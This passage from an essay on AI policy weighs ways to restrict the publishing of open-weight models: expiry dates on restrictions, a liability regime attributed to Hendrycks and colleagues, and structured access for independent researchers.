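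An expiry date would make the government justify a restriction again after a fixed period. Gomes recommends this together with tamper-evident records of every decision and a formal role for civil-society groups. An expiry date also fits the reasoning of Hendrycks and colleagues, who see nonproliferation as a way to give society time to become more resilient. But letting a restriction lapse by accident would be a serious mistake, so a restriction on the most dangerous capabilities should perhaps continue until reviewers decide.

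Hendrycks and colleagues would avoid licensing altogether, because safeguards change every year and most agencies lack the expertise to keep up. Instead, they would presume a developer partly responsible when someone uses its model to cause great harm. No official could block a developer from publishing. But the threat of a lawsuit would do little to deter a developer beyond the courts' reach, and no company could pay for a pandemic, so liability is better suited to harms that a company can afford to compensate.

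None of these protections stops a closed developer from benefiting when the law keeps open competitors out. A government could therefore require any developer that is barred from publishing a model, or that sells a closed model of similar capability, to give independent researchers and defenders access on terms that a public body sets. Like other forms of structured access, this would preserve much of the value of open weights for research and defence but do less for people who fear the government.
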